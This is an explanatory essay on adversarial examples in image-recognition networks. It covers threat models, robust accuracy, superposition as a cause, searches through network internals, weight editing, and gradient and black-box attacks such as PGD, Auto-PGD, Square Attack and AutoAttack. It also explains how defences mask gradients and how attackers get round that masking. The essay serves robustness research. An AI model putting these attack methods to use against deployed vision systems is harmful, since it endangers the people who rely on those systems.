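# Why adversarial examples in deep networks are hard to find and hard to fix

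## What an adversarial example is, and what finding or fixing one would mean

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a neural network gets it wrong, although a person would still label it correctly. In the usual illustration, a network labels a photograph "panda", then labels it as another animal after someone adds a faint pattern. The two pictures can look identical to a person, as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) notes. Researchers have produced the same effect in systems that transcribe speech or screen files for malware, but most of the work concerns image recognition, where the effect is easiest to show.

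Two groups independently discovered adversarial examples in 2013, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards agency NIST. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image network of the day, labelled correctly, and computed a barely visible change to each that made the network label it "ostrich". Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), who 
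approached the problem from computer security, got malicious PDF files past a detector and altered a handwritten "3" until a classifier took it for a "7". Their paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, was published in 2013, but its online copy is dated 2017. Attacks on learned filters go back further, to 2004, when researchers got spam past simple filters by changing the wording, according to *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020). The 2013 results were surprising because such small changes were enough.

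### The network as a function

To a computer, a picture is a list of numbers. A greyscale digit from MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten numerals, has 28 × 28 pixels, so it is a list of 784 numbers, each a brightness between 0 and 255. A colour picture needs three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. An image classifier takes such a list, x, and computes a score for each possible label. The label with the highest score is the classifier's answer, written f(x).

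The network turns pixel values into scores through layers of simple arithmetic, multiplying the inputs at each layer by numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. It starts with random values, runs labelled pictures through the network, measures how wrong the scores are, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many thousands of times. The resulting function gives an answer for every possible list of pixel values, including a vast number of pictures that no camera ever took, but training checked it only on the pictures in the training set.

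### The definition, and the size of 8/255

Take a picture x with the true label y, and suppose the network classifies it correctly, so that f(x) = y. An adversarial example for x is a picture x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ y and D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

D is some measure of the distance between two pictures, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation limit, the largest distance allowed. The perturbation is the difference x′ − x. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives essentially this definition, along with the assumption that a change that small does not alter what the picture really shows, so the right label is still y. The formula uses ε in place of a person's judgement.

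Serban and colleagues list three common choices of D: the number of pixels that differ, the ordinary Euclidean distance, and the largest change to any single value. A limit of 8/255 usually refers to the largest change. Every number in the picture may change at once, each by at most eight brightness steps, or about 3 per cent of the range, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Someone who sees only the altered picture will normally notice nothing, but may see a faint grain in smooth areas such as sky when comparing it with the original. The ostrich pictures were changed even less. Their average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, under two steps out of 255, and Szegedy and colleagues had to print the differences at ten times their strength to make them visible.

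How well ε stands in for a person's judgment depends on how the change is measured. Biggio and colleagues capped the total change to a digit at 5,000 brightness steps, summed over all 784 pixels. That is enough to change every pixel by about six steps or to turn about twenty pixels from black to white. In one version of their attack, the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7, and it is unclear whether a person would still call it a 3. Such an image satisfies the formula but may well fail the definition in words.

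### Ordinary mistakes and random noise

All classifiers make mistakes on unmodified pictures. Labeling a hastily written "4" with a closed top as a "9" is an ordinary test error. Nobody planned it, a human reader might hesitate too, and fresh test pictures give a fair estimate of how often such errors happen. The speckle that a cheap camera sensor adds in the dark is random noise. It changes nearly every pixel, but the changes don't depend on the network.

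Szegedy and colleagues measured all of these on the same three small networks, each trained on half of the MNIST training digits.

| What the network received | Size of the change (brightness from 0 to 1) | Share misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched test digits | none | 2.0–2.1% |
| Test digits with random noise | 0.06 | 2.2–2.6% |
| Test digits altered to defeat that network | 0.058–0.062 | 100% |

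The 100 per cent error rate was guaranteed, because the procedure searched for the smallest change to each digit that caused an error. The finding is how small those changes were. Random noise of the same size hardly affected the error rate. In a related trial with noise strong enough to make the digits barely readable, the classifier still got 51 per cent of them right. The direction of the change therefore matters far more than its size. Researchers still disagree about why networks are so sensitive to changes in certain directions.

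These were tiny networks on an easy task, but *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) repeats the warning that a high score on a test set can hide this weakness.

### Threat models

Whether a network counts as vulnerable depends on what the attacker may do. A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular one, such as "ostrich" (a targeted attack). The capabilities are the changes the attacker is allowed to make. For pictures, the attacker may often change each value by at most 8/255. For Biggio and colleagues' PDF files, the attacker could add material but not remove any, because removal tends to corrupt the file.

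Attackers differ mainly in whether they have white-box or black-box access to the network. A white-box attacker has the weights and can therefore compute the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the network's error fastest. A black-box attacker has neither the weights nor the gradient, and can at most submit pictures and look at the answers. Even so, Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries. An attacker can also build the example on their own network and hope that it transfers, meaning that it fools the other network too. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume white-box access regardless. A network that withstands an attacker who knows everything about it also withstands one who knows less, but the reverse does not hold.

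It is slightly unrealistic to assume an attacker who can shift each pixel value by up to eight steps out of 255 and do nothing else. Anyone who can edit the image file could usually do more, and someone putting a sticker on a road sign cannot change most of the pixels. Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers found 100 adversarial samples among 4,600 that a commercial phishing-page detector had flagged as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of computing pixel changes. Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-change threat model matches real threats poorly, but defend it because a network that fails there will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, likewise treat passing this test as necessary but not sufficient for security, and add that even this "toy" problem remains largely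 unsolved. The 8/255 test is therefore best taken as a minimum standard for networks, since it predicts poorly what attackers will do.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network classifies correctly under every allowed change. Nobody can compute it by trying every change. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers, and a limit of 8/255 leaves each number up to 17 whole-step settings, so the number of allowed versions of one picture has about 3,780 digits. In practice, researchers run a set of attacks on each picture and count it as correct only if none of them succeeds. The standard set is AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and is used by the public leaderboard RobustBench.

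*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks on that leaderboard at 8/255. The most robust network classifies 93.6 per cent of untouched pictures correctly and 75.28 per cent under attack; the averages for all 98 are 87.5 and 53.4 per cent. The attack success rate is the share of pictures the network classifies correctly when untouched but gets wrong under attack. For the most robust network, it is (93.6 − 75.28) / 93.6, or about 20 per cent.

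These figures should be read alongside accuracy on untouched pictures, because even a useless network can have a low attack success rate. A network that outputs "cat" for every picture is immune to perturbations, but its robust accuracy on ten equally common classes is only 10 per cent. Less extreme defences also lose accuracy on untouched pictures. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) observed that no network had yet resisted attack while keeping top accuracy on such pictures. In Bunzel's comparison, the best undefended network reaches 99.5 per cent on them, 5.9 points more than the most robust network.

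Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, since a better attack might break pictures that current attacks don't. Saving computation can also affect the result. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used 40-step attacks instead of 100-step ones, on a quarter of the test pictures, and its figures were about half a point above the leaderboard's. Carlini and colleagues also insist on counting picture by picture across attacks. If the network classifies 100 pictures correctly, and one attack breaks 20 of them and another breaks a different 20, the network withstands both attacks on 60 pictures, not 80.

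### Easy for the attacker, hard for the defender

Making one adversarial example takes little computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* reports that it takes dozens of forward and backward passes through the network, compared with a single forward pass to classify a picture. Szegedy and colleagues found an adversarial example for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. It therefore seems odd to call such inputs hard to find.

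An attacker needs only one version of one picture that the network misclassifies, while a defender needs to know every such version of every picture the network will ever receive, or know the cause and remove the failures without listing them. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender must show that *no* attack works.

Ordinary testing is very unlikely to find rare failures. In one example, a system fails on one random input in a billion, so a million random trials have just under one chance in a thousand of exposing the fault. Deliberate attacks find failures far more effectively than random trials, so they are worth running even where nobody expects an attacker. If a determined search finds no failures, the system is unlikely to encounter one by chance.

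A search that finds no adversarial example doesn't show that none exists. AutoAttack found none for three quarters of the test pictures when run against the most robust network in Bunzel's comparison, but it may have missed some. Biggio and colleagues ran into this problem in 2013. The neural networks in their malware test looked much more secure than the other classifiers because the networks' output was almost flat for most malicious files, which stopped a search that followed the gradient. When the researchers added a term that pulled the search towards the features of harmless files, the attack evaded the networks far more often.

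### What "fixed" can mean

Suppose a defender finds an altered picture of a stop sign that her network labels as a speed limit, and retrains the network. She may call the problem fixed because the network now labels that picture "stop sign". This kind of fix is easy to achieve and check, but it gives little protection, since an attacker can compute a new perturbation of the original photograph against the new weights.

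She may mean that the network now resists this kind of attack. She reruns the attack that produced the picture, this time on many photographs, and it no longer succeeds. This is a much better result, if it is real. Carlini and colleagues point out that many defences are close to perfect against a fast attack that takes a single step along the gradient, and that training on a weak attack can leave a network whose gradients point in useless directions. The network then still fails on some inputs, but that attack no longer finds them.

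Or she may mean that no allowed change works, so every version of the picture within ε gets the right label. Showing this takes a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no allowed change alters the network's answer on a given input. Running more attacks cannot show it. Carlini and colleagues stress that such a proof covers only a specific set of pictures, not new ones. A certificate for 8/255 also does not cover a change of 9/255, a rotation or a sticker.

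True robust accuracy is at least the share of test pictures that are both correct and certified, and at most the share that survives attack. Among the defences that Vassilev and colleagues consider most promising, adversarial training (training on attacks recomputed at every step) aims to raise the share that survives attack, while randomized smoothing and formal verification aim to raise the certified share. All of them reduce accuracy or require a great deal of computation.

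### The defender's steps

Biggio and colleagues described the designer's task as finding weaknesses before an adversary does, working out how much harm they allow, and devising countermeasures. For an image-recognition network, the defender would look at the weights first, because a weakness visible there would need no search. If the weights do not reveal it, she has to search for inputs that cause errors, using the attacker's own methods. An input that causes an error as a computer file may not cause one as a printed object in front of a camera, so she checks whether the error persists through changes of angle, distance and light, and then measures where the attack works in real scenes and on real vehicles. She also has to distinguish errors caused by the attacker from those caused by an unusual pose or poor light alone. She then has to explain the weakness, since the choice of repair depends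 on the explanation. The repair starts with retraining on the failures she has found and may go on to more data or a larger network. Finally, she tries to prove that no failure remains within a stated limit.

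## Looking for the weakness in the network's weights

A programmer who finds that a payroll program deducts the wrong tax can usually trace the error to one line, see what it was meant to do, and correct it without affecting the parts of the program that don't use it. A defender whose network mislabels a stop sign can also inspect the complete program, by printing every weight. But an image network has millions of weights, and nobody wrote any of them for a purpose. Training set them all together, and most of them affect every answer. Changing one weight shifts the score for "stop sign" slightly, along with the scores for cats and lorries.

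She could look at units, also called neurons, which are larger than weights. Each layer consists of units, and each unit combines numbers from the layer before into one number, its activation. If every unit responded to one recognisable property, such as fur or a wheel, she could look for the unit behind the error. Many units come close to this. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, examined 50 units in a late layer of CLIP, an OpenAI network that learned to match pictures with captions. They judged 76 per cent of the units interpretable, found that 18 per cent responded to several unrelated things, and could not interpret the remaining 6 per cent.

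They also describe a unit in an older network, InceptionV1, that responds to both cars and cat heads. When researchers synthesised pictures to activate the unit strongly, they got a whole cat's head, whiskers included, as well as the chrome and corners of a car. The unit therefore responds to two different things, not just to a resemblance between headlights and cats' eyes. A defender who switched it off to fix an error about cats would damage the network's handling of cars.

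Some knowledge isn't stored in any single unit. *Multimodal neurons*, OpenAI's summary of the same work, reports that CLIP can often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco unit. They also couldn't break the concept down neatly into units for things like "California" and "city". They suspect that the network stores it as a pattern across many units.

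### Five features in two units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain how a single unit can come to represent several properties of the input. They call these properties features, and assume that a network represents each one as a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activation across the units of a layer. Two units have room for only two directions at right angles, but they can represent more features if the directions aren't all at right angles. Representing more features than there are units in this way is called superposition.

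The researchers trained tiny networks to squeeze five features into two units and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, it kept all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

The pentagon shows what can go wrong. Its features, in order, are fur, wheel, wing, flame and leaf. The network reads a feature by measuring how far the activation extends along that feature's direction. A feature at full strength adds 1 to its own reading, 0.31 to each neighbour's (the cosine of 72°), and −0.81 to each of the other two (the cosine of 144°). Suppose that, to remove this overlap, the network subtracts 0.35 from every reading and then sets any negative result to zero.

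| | Fur | Wheel | Wing | Flame | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only fur present: raw reading | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| After clean-up | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel and leaf present, no fur: raw reading | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| After clean-up | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network's output is right when only one feature is present, but when a wheel and a leaf appear together, it outputs only fur. Training doesn't fix this error because such combinations are rare in the training pictures, but an attacker can choose any combination.

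Using two features at full strength is a large change, but in a bigger layer the attacker can make many tiny changes instead. Suppose fur overlaps with 400 other features by 0.05 each, half of them positively and half negatively. The attacker raises the features that overlap positively by 0.03 and lowers the others by 0.03. Each change adds only 0.0015 to the reading for fur, but together they add 0.6, well above the threshold of 0.35. Changing fur itself by 0.03 would have added only 0.03. If the 400 changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 0.03 in either direction. This matches the gap between random and computed changes in the 2013 digit experiments.

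### Does superposition cause adversarial examples?

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea on their small networks, changing each input by up to a tenth of the average input's size. As superposition set in, vulnerability rose to more than three times that of a network without superposition, closely following the number of features per dimension. They added that the weakness may persist even with unlimited training data, because packing features together is the best solution when features are rare. But they were hesitant about how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice, since there are good theories that don't depend on it.

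Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, make a bolder case. They trained 30 small networks to represent 100 features with 20 units, and varied how often each feature appeared, from always to one time in ten. The rarer the features, the more of them a network packed in and the more vulnerable it became, apart from a dip where features lay in exactly opposite pairs. In the reverse experiment, networks trained on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs packed in fewer features. In the one pair they compared closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one. But the robust networks were often more robust than their number of features predicted, so the amount of packing doesn't fully explain robustness even in these small networks.

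Nobody can count the features in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis looked for superposition indirectly, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to rebuild a layer's activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary of features, which should be harder when superposition is heavy. They applied autoencoders to versions of ResNet18, a standard image network, that other researchers had trained against attacks of different strengths. The more robust the version, the smaller the rebuilding error. Attacks also activated more dictionary entries. In the last stage of the network, clean pictures activated 126 entries on average, compared with 351 for pictures altered by a multi-step attack and only 128 for those altered by a single-step attack.

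These results fit the theory, but they are weaker evidence than the toy results. Training against attacks changes a network in many ways, and some other change might make its activations easier to rebuild, though Gorton and Lewis could not think of one. They concede that they cannot vary superposition in a real network to test whether robustness changes with it.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, got closer to doing that. They began with a toy classifier. When it had as many units as classes, 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples, but when it had fewer, attacks succeeded. The toy classifier also suggests why attacks transfer between networks. When the training data determined which features tended to occur together, separately trained networks arranged their features almost identically,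 and 98 per cent of attacks on one worked on another. When features occurred independently, the arrangements differed and 5 per cent of attacks transferred. Other researchers have since reproduced the main toy results.

They then inserted a narrow layer just before the final scores of vision transformers, a common modern type of image network. This layer forced the classes to share directions. An attack that makes the network classify a truck as a car also changes the scores for horse and ship, and they tried to predict these side effects from the final layer's weights alone. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the predicted and actual side effects had a correlation of 0.89 when the narrow layer had two units, but only 0.16 when it had ten.

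The two-unit network classified only 58.7 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, against 89.3 per cent for the ten-unit network, so the theory predicts attacks best in a network that few people would use. Attacks still succeeded against the ten-unit network, but overlap between the classes explained little of their shape. One result brings the theory nearer to ordinary practice: in a network without any narrow layer, a strong penalty on large weights during training, which is a standard technique, raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but isn't necessary for them. That seems right on this evidence, and it means a defender can't assume that superposition caused a particular error.

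She also can't easily map the overlaps. In an informal research note, *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call interference in the weights a central issue for anyone who wants to go from explaining a network's answer on one example to reasoning about the whole network.

### Weaknesses that people found by looking inside

Even so, people have found weaknesses by inspecting networks. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) fed a million training pictures through InceptionV1 and recorded the activations at one random spot in each. They arranged the activations on a flat map with similar ones close together, divided the map into a grid, and synthesised a picture for the average activation in each cell. Together, the pictures show what a layer commonly responds to.

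Researchers compared the charts for "grey whale" and "great white shark" and noticed a cell that seemed to represent both the red stitching on a baseball and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network labelled it "great white shark". They tested ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each. The patches changed the label to the intended one about 40% of the time, or about half the time when the researchers chose the best corner and size. A person would still see a whale, but the baseball is plainly visible, so the attack falls outside the 8/255 threat model.

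The atlas misses a lot. Carter and colleagues say that patches computed by an attack algorithm work far more reliably than theirs, and that many comparisons between classes reveal no usable patch. The atlas also shows only activations that occur in the sampled pictures, and it doesn't show how they combine. The wheel and leaf in the pentagon would each appear on it, but it would not show that the network treats the combination as fur.

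Goh and colleagues found units in CLIP that respond to an idea in any form, including writing. One responds to piggy banks and to a string of dollar signs. This suggested an attack: labelling an object as something else, using only pen and paper. To measure this attack, they overlaid a word or symbol eight times on each of 1,000 photographs, changing 7 to 8 per cent of the pixels.

| Text added | Intended label | How the researchers found it | Photographs that took the label |
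|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | waste container | inspecting units | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | trying class names | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | inspecting units | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | inspecting units | 36.4% |

The idea came from inspecting the network, since nobody would try "trash" on a network they didn't know could recognize text. But looking through the units for further cases yielded only three attacks, while trying the names of the classes yielded six, including "rifle", "pizza" and "iPod", and required no understanding of any unit.

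In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) automated the search for misleading combinations like the whale and the baseball. Their program first computes artificial patches that fool the network. It then searches 265,457 ordinary pictures for those that produce similar activations, tests the best 300, and keeps ten. It found working patches for all nine cases that earlier researchers had found by hand. For 5,000 pairs of classes that the network tended to confuse, it produced 50,000 patches, of which 3,451 worked on at least half of the photographs. Many are easy to describe. For example, pasting a cat onto a photograph of an envelope makes the network classify it as a "carton".

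The method mostly failed between unlike classes. The researchers tried to make the network label clothing as traffic objects, because pedestrians wear clothing. Only one of 1,000 ordinary pictures fooled the network at least half the time. The artificial patches usually did, so the weakness existed, but almost none of it took a form that a person could describe.

Measuring the share of faults a method misses requires knowing what the faults are, so Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve in a network. One fault, for example, made the network answer "bullfrog" when a smiley emoji appeared anywhere in the picture. They used nine tools to synthesise pictures of the triggers, and asked 100 people per tool to pick the real trigger from eight options, where guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. On average,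 people chose correctly no more than 50 per cent of the time with any single tool, and none of the tools helped much with faults triggered by the texture of the whole picture, such as wood grain. Planted faults tend to be unusually strong associations, so natural ones may well be harder to find.

### Saliency maps

The most familiar way to look inside an image network is a saliency map, which colours the parts of a picture that supposedly contributed most to the answer. If the network labels a stop sign "speed limit" and the map highlights a sticker in the corner, the defender has reason to suspect that the sticker caused the error.

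Casper and colleagues used the same planted faults to check such maps, because they knew exactly where the trigger was. They ran 16 methods on pictures that contained a trigger patch and measured how well each map matched the patch's outline. Most of the methods struggled to do better than an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no information about the network. A map can therefore look convincing because it traces the objects in the scene, yet reveal very little about why the network gave its answer.

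This test was also easy because the defender already had a picture that triggered the fault, which is usually what she is looking for, and because the cause was a compact patch. A perturbation of 8/255 can cover the entire picture, so even a perfect map of where it acts might highlight all of it. An attacker can also design a patch that both fools the network and makes the map highlight some other part of the scene.

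### Editing the weights directly

A defender who has found a fault and can describe it might still hope to correct it in the weights, without collecting new pictures and retraining.

The pentagon shows why this is delicate. She can't edit the weights that carry the two units' activations to the next layer so that fur has a different effect while wheel and wing keep theirs exactly. Those weights act on only two numbers, so their effect on wheel and wing, which point in different directions, determines their effect on every other direction, including fur. Real layers have hundreds of units, and the features that an edit disturbs may rarely matter, so she may be able to keep the damage small. But where features outnumber units, she can't in general change the effect of one feature without changing the effect of others.

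Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, treat a layer as a memory that turns one pattern of activation, the key k, into another, the value v. To make a network treat snowy roads as ordinary roads, they take the key from a picture with snow and the value from the same picture without it, then look for new weights W′ that bring W′k as close as possible to v. They restrict the change to a simple form that takes account of the layer's other keys, to disturb other concepts as little as possible.

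Editing the network with one doctored photograph of a police van reduced its errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow. Ordinary retraining on the same photograph didn't help. To check for side effects, the researchers tested the edited network on the 246 ImageNet test pictures that contain snow, and accuracy fell from 92.27 to 91.05 per cent, a loss of three pictures. They also edited CLIP, which the written word "iPod" could mislead, by mapping the word to a blank area. That single edit removed all the errors the label had caused in their tests. Retraining CLIP on the same example also fixed many of these errors, but tended to cause new ones. The retrained network might associate the word "iPod" with whatever object was in the training example, or get worse at recognising real iPods.

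These are good results for faults that the defender can name. But the edit for "iPod" isn't aimed at "pizza" or "trash", and she must discover each word before she can blank it out. It's harder to see what she would edit for a faint perturbation that nudges hundreds of features at once, because there is no single concept to rewrite.

In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) pursue the stricter goal of a repair that comes with a proof. Like a certificate, the proof covers only specified inputs, so the defender still has to test the new weights on others, as Santurkar and colleagues did with their snow pictures.

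### What the attacker can do without

An attacker with white-box access understands the network's millions of weights no better than a defender does, but hardly needs to. The attack requires only the gradient, which standard software computes from the weights automatically.

An attacker needs little understanding of a network to exploit its weaknesses, as the toy networks of Stevinson and colleagues show. Because the researchers knew how every feature was arranged, they could derive the best way to turn class j into class k. The ideal perturbation is proportional to Wᵀ(w_k − w_j), where W is the matrix that turns inputs into activations, and w_j and w_k are the directions for the two classes. They then ran a standard attack that takes repeated small steps along the gradient. Its perturbations closely matched the ideal ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same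 direction and random perturbations score 0. The attack exploited the overlaps between features without using a list of the features. A defender who wants to remove those overlaps needs that list, and for a full-sized network researchers have at best a partial one.

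## Searching for inputs that fail

A defender who cannot find the weakness by inspecting the weights has to search for images that trigger it. Random changes within the perturbation limit, the obvious method, hardly ever change the network's answer. This is true even of a very vulnerable network, and a small calculation shows why.

Take a toy classifier for CIFAR-10 pictures. It multiplies each of the 3,072 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. It answers "cat" if the total is above zero and "dog" if it is below. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 0.5. An attacker may change each value by 8/255, or about 0.031, which moves the score by only 0.0003. But if they lower every value that has a positive weight and raise every value that has a negative one, all the changes push the same way, and the score falls by

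3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

The cat now scores −0.46, so the classifier answers "dog". If the attacker tosses a coin for each value instead, about half the changes push the score up and half push it down. They mostly cancel, and what remains typically has a size of

√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017.

The aligned change is about 55 (√3,072) times as effective, though both alter every pixel by the same amount. The ratio grows with the size of the picture, reaching 388 for a typical ImageNet input with 150,528 values.

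For the classifier to label this cat a dog, at least 2,333 of the 3,072 changes must go the right way. If the direction of each change is chosen by coin toss, 1,536 will be right on average, and the count will rarely be more than about 60 away from that. The chance of reaching 2,333 is below one in 10¹⁷⁹. A tester who tried a million random combinations of changes would probably never see the score move by even 0.1, and might well conclude that the classifier was safe.

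Real networks are not simple sums, and researchers disagree about whether they are also vulnerable because tiny effects add up. But a search for inputs that fail only needs a good guess about whether to raise or lower each pixel's value.

### Following the gradient

The gradient supplies that guess. The simplest attack that uses it is the fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The attacker runs the picture through the network and computes the loss L, a number that is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Standard software then works backwards through the layers, as it does in training, but continues past the weights to the pixels. The result is one number per pixel value, showing how fast the loss would rise if that value rose. The attacker keeps only the sign of each number and takes one full-sized step:

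x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L).

This is the best possible attack on the toy classifier, because the gradient depends only on the weights and is the same for every picture. In a deep network the gradient changes with the picture, so a direction that was right at the start of a large step may be wrong by the end.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that starts from a random point within the limit. It computes the gradient there, moves every value a small step according to the gradient's sign, pulls back any value that has gone too far, and repeats with a fresh gradient. For example, if a pixel value was originally 120 and may change by up to 8, it can range from 112 to 128. The attack might start it at 117 and move it by 2 at a time. If its gradient stays positive,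 the value rises to 119, 121 and so on up to 127, then stops at 128. If changes elsewhere in the picture reverse the gradient's sign, the value comes back down.

PGD takes little compute and usually works well, but in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identified its fixed step size as one of two common reasons it falls short. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with very large steps to explore the allowed range. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point so far if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best result has stopped improving.

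The other reason is the usual loss. If a network is extremely confident in the correct label, the computer rounds that label's probability to 1 and the gradient to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 can therefore stop the attack without changing any of the network's answers. Croce and Hein's alternative loss divides the difference between the correct label's score and the highest other score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change the loss. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, Auto-PGD with the usual loss left 79.67 per cent of pictures correctly classified, and with a targeted form of the new loss it left 41.16 per cent.

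Zero gradients can arise unintentionally. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found them in ordinary trained networks that read marks on ballots, and traced them to rounding on graphics processors. A modified version of Croce and Hein's loss avoided the problem.

### Searching when the weights are hidden

A black-box attacker who can submit pictures and see the scores can do far better than random guessing. On the toy classifier, the attacker starts from a random pattern of changes, reverses the change to one pixel value, submits the picture, and keeps the reversal if the cat score fell. The attacker still doesn't know in advance which reversals will help, but keeping the ones that do makes an otherwise impossible search practical. After about 1,600 queries the classifier labels the cat a dog, and after 3,072 every change lowers the cat score.

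Square Attack, the best-known method of this kind, changes square patches of the picture because deep networks respond more to these than to single pixels. If the network returns only a label, not scores, the attacker can start from a picture that already gets the wrong label and gradually move it towards the original while keeping the label wrong.

An attacker who cannot submit trial pictures can make adversarial examples on their own network, for instance with PGD, and rely on them transferring to the target. It is hard to say how often this works, despite the large literature. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, found no standard framework for comparing transfer attacks and warned that existing assessments may be biased as a result.

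A defender needs both methods even though she has the weights of her own network, because they still work when something is wrong with the gradient.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack for this reason. It combines two forms of Auto-PGD with two quite different searches. One form of Auto-PGD uses the usual loss and tries to produce any wrong label, while the other uses the new loss and targets each of the nine most likely wrong labels in turn. The other two searches are FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and Square Attack, which is run with 5,000 queries. All settings are fixed, so a defender cannot weaken the test by choosing them badly.

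Results for three defended CIFAR-10 networks, with perturbations limited to about 8/255, show why testing with one attack is not enough. The k-winners-take-all defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer and sets the rest to zero.

| Share still correct (%) | Adversarial training | k-winners-take-all | Defence by Pang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched pictures | 87.14 | 79.28 | 93.52 |
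| Auto-PGD, usual loss | 44.75 | 39.99 | 89.48 |
| Auto-PGD, new loss | 44.28 | 32.34 | 0.00 |
| FAB | 44.75 | 79.28 | 0.00 |
| Square Attack | 53.10 | 20.44 | 35.82 |
| All four together | 44.04 | 18.50 | 0.00 |
| Originally reported | 47.04 | 52.4 | 31.4 |

On the k-winners network, FAB found no adversarial examples, while Square Attack found them for most images. Auto-PGD with the usual loss made the third network look almost fully robust, though it was not robust at all. On the adversarially trained network, the three gradient attacks gave results within half a point of each other.

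Croce and Hein ran the AutoAttack set on 49 networks from published defence papers. In 48 cases the robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, by more than 10 points in 13 of them and by more than 30 in eight. In the remaining case, the two figures differed by 0.03 points. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nearly all its networks without adversarial training to below 10 per cent.

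Even with four attacks, AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and later work has lowered that bound. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) presents an attack that succeeds more often than AutoAttack on 95 of 105 robust networks. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack only as a minimal test for new defences, but many papers have treated it as the final one.

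### When the search fails and the weakness remains

Suppose the defender rounds every brightness to the nearest multiple of 8 before the toy classifier receives it. A very small change to a pixel now usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But raising a value by 8 always raises its rounded version by 8, so the original attack still lowers the score by 0.96, as much as it did without rounding.

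Researchers call this a masked gradient. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways defences produce one, and how an attacker can get round each. Some defences include a step, like the rounding, that has no useful gradient. The attacker runs the picture through the real defence but computes the gradient as if that step left its input unchanged. On the toy classifier this recovers the weights, and the attack works again. Other defences alter the picture at random before classifying it, so the gradient from any one run is misleading. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs, a technique called expectation over transformation, which came from work on simulated camera views. A third group passes the picture through so many rounds of computation that the gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control. For these,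 the attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables.

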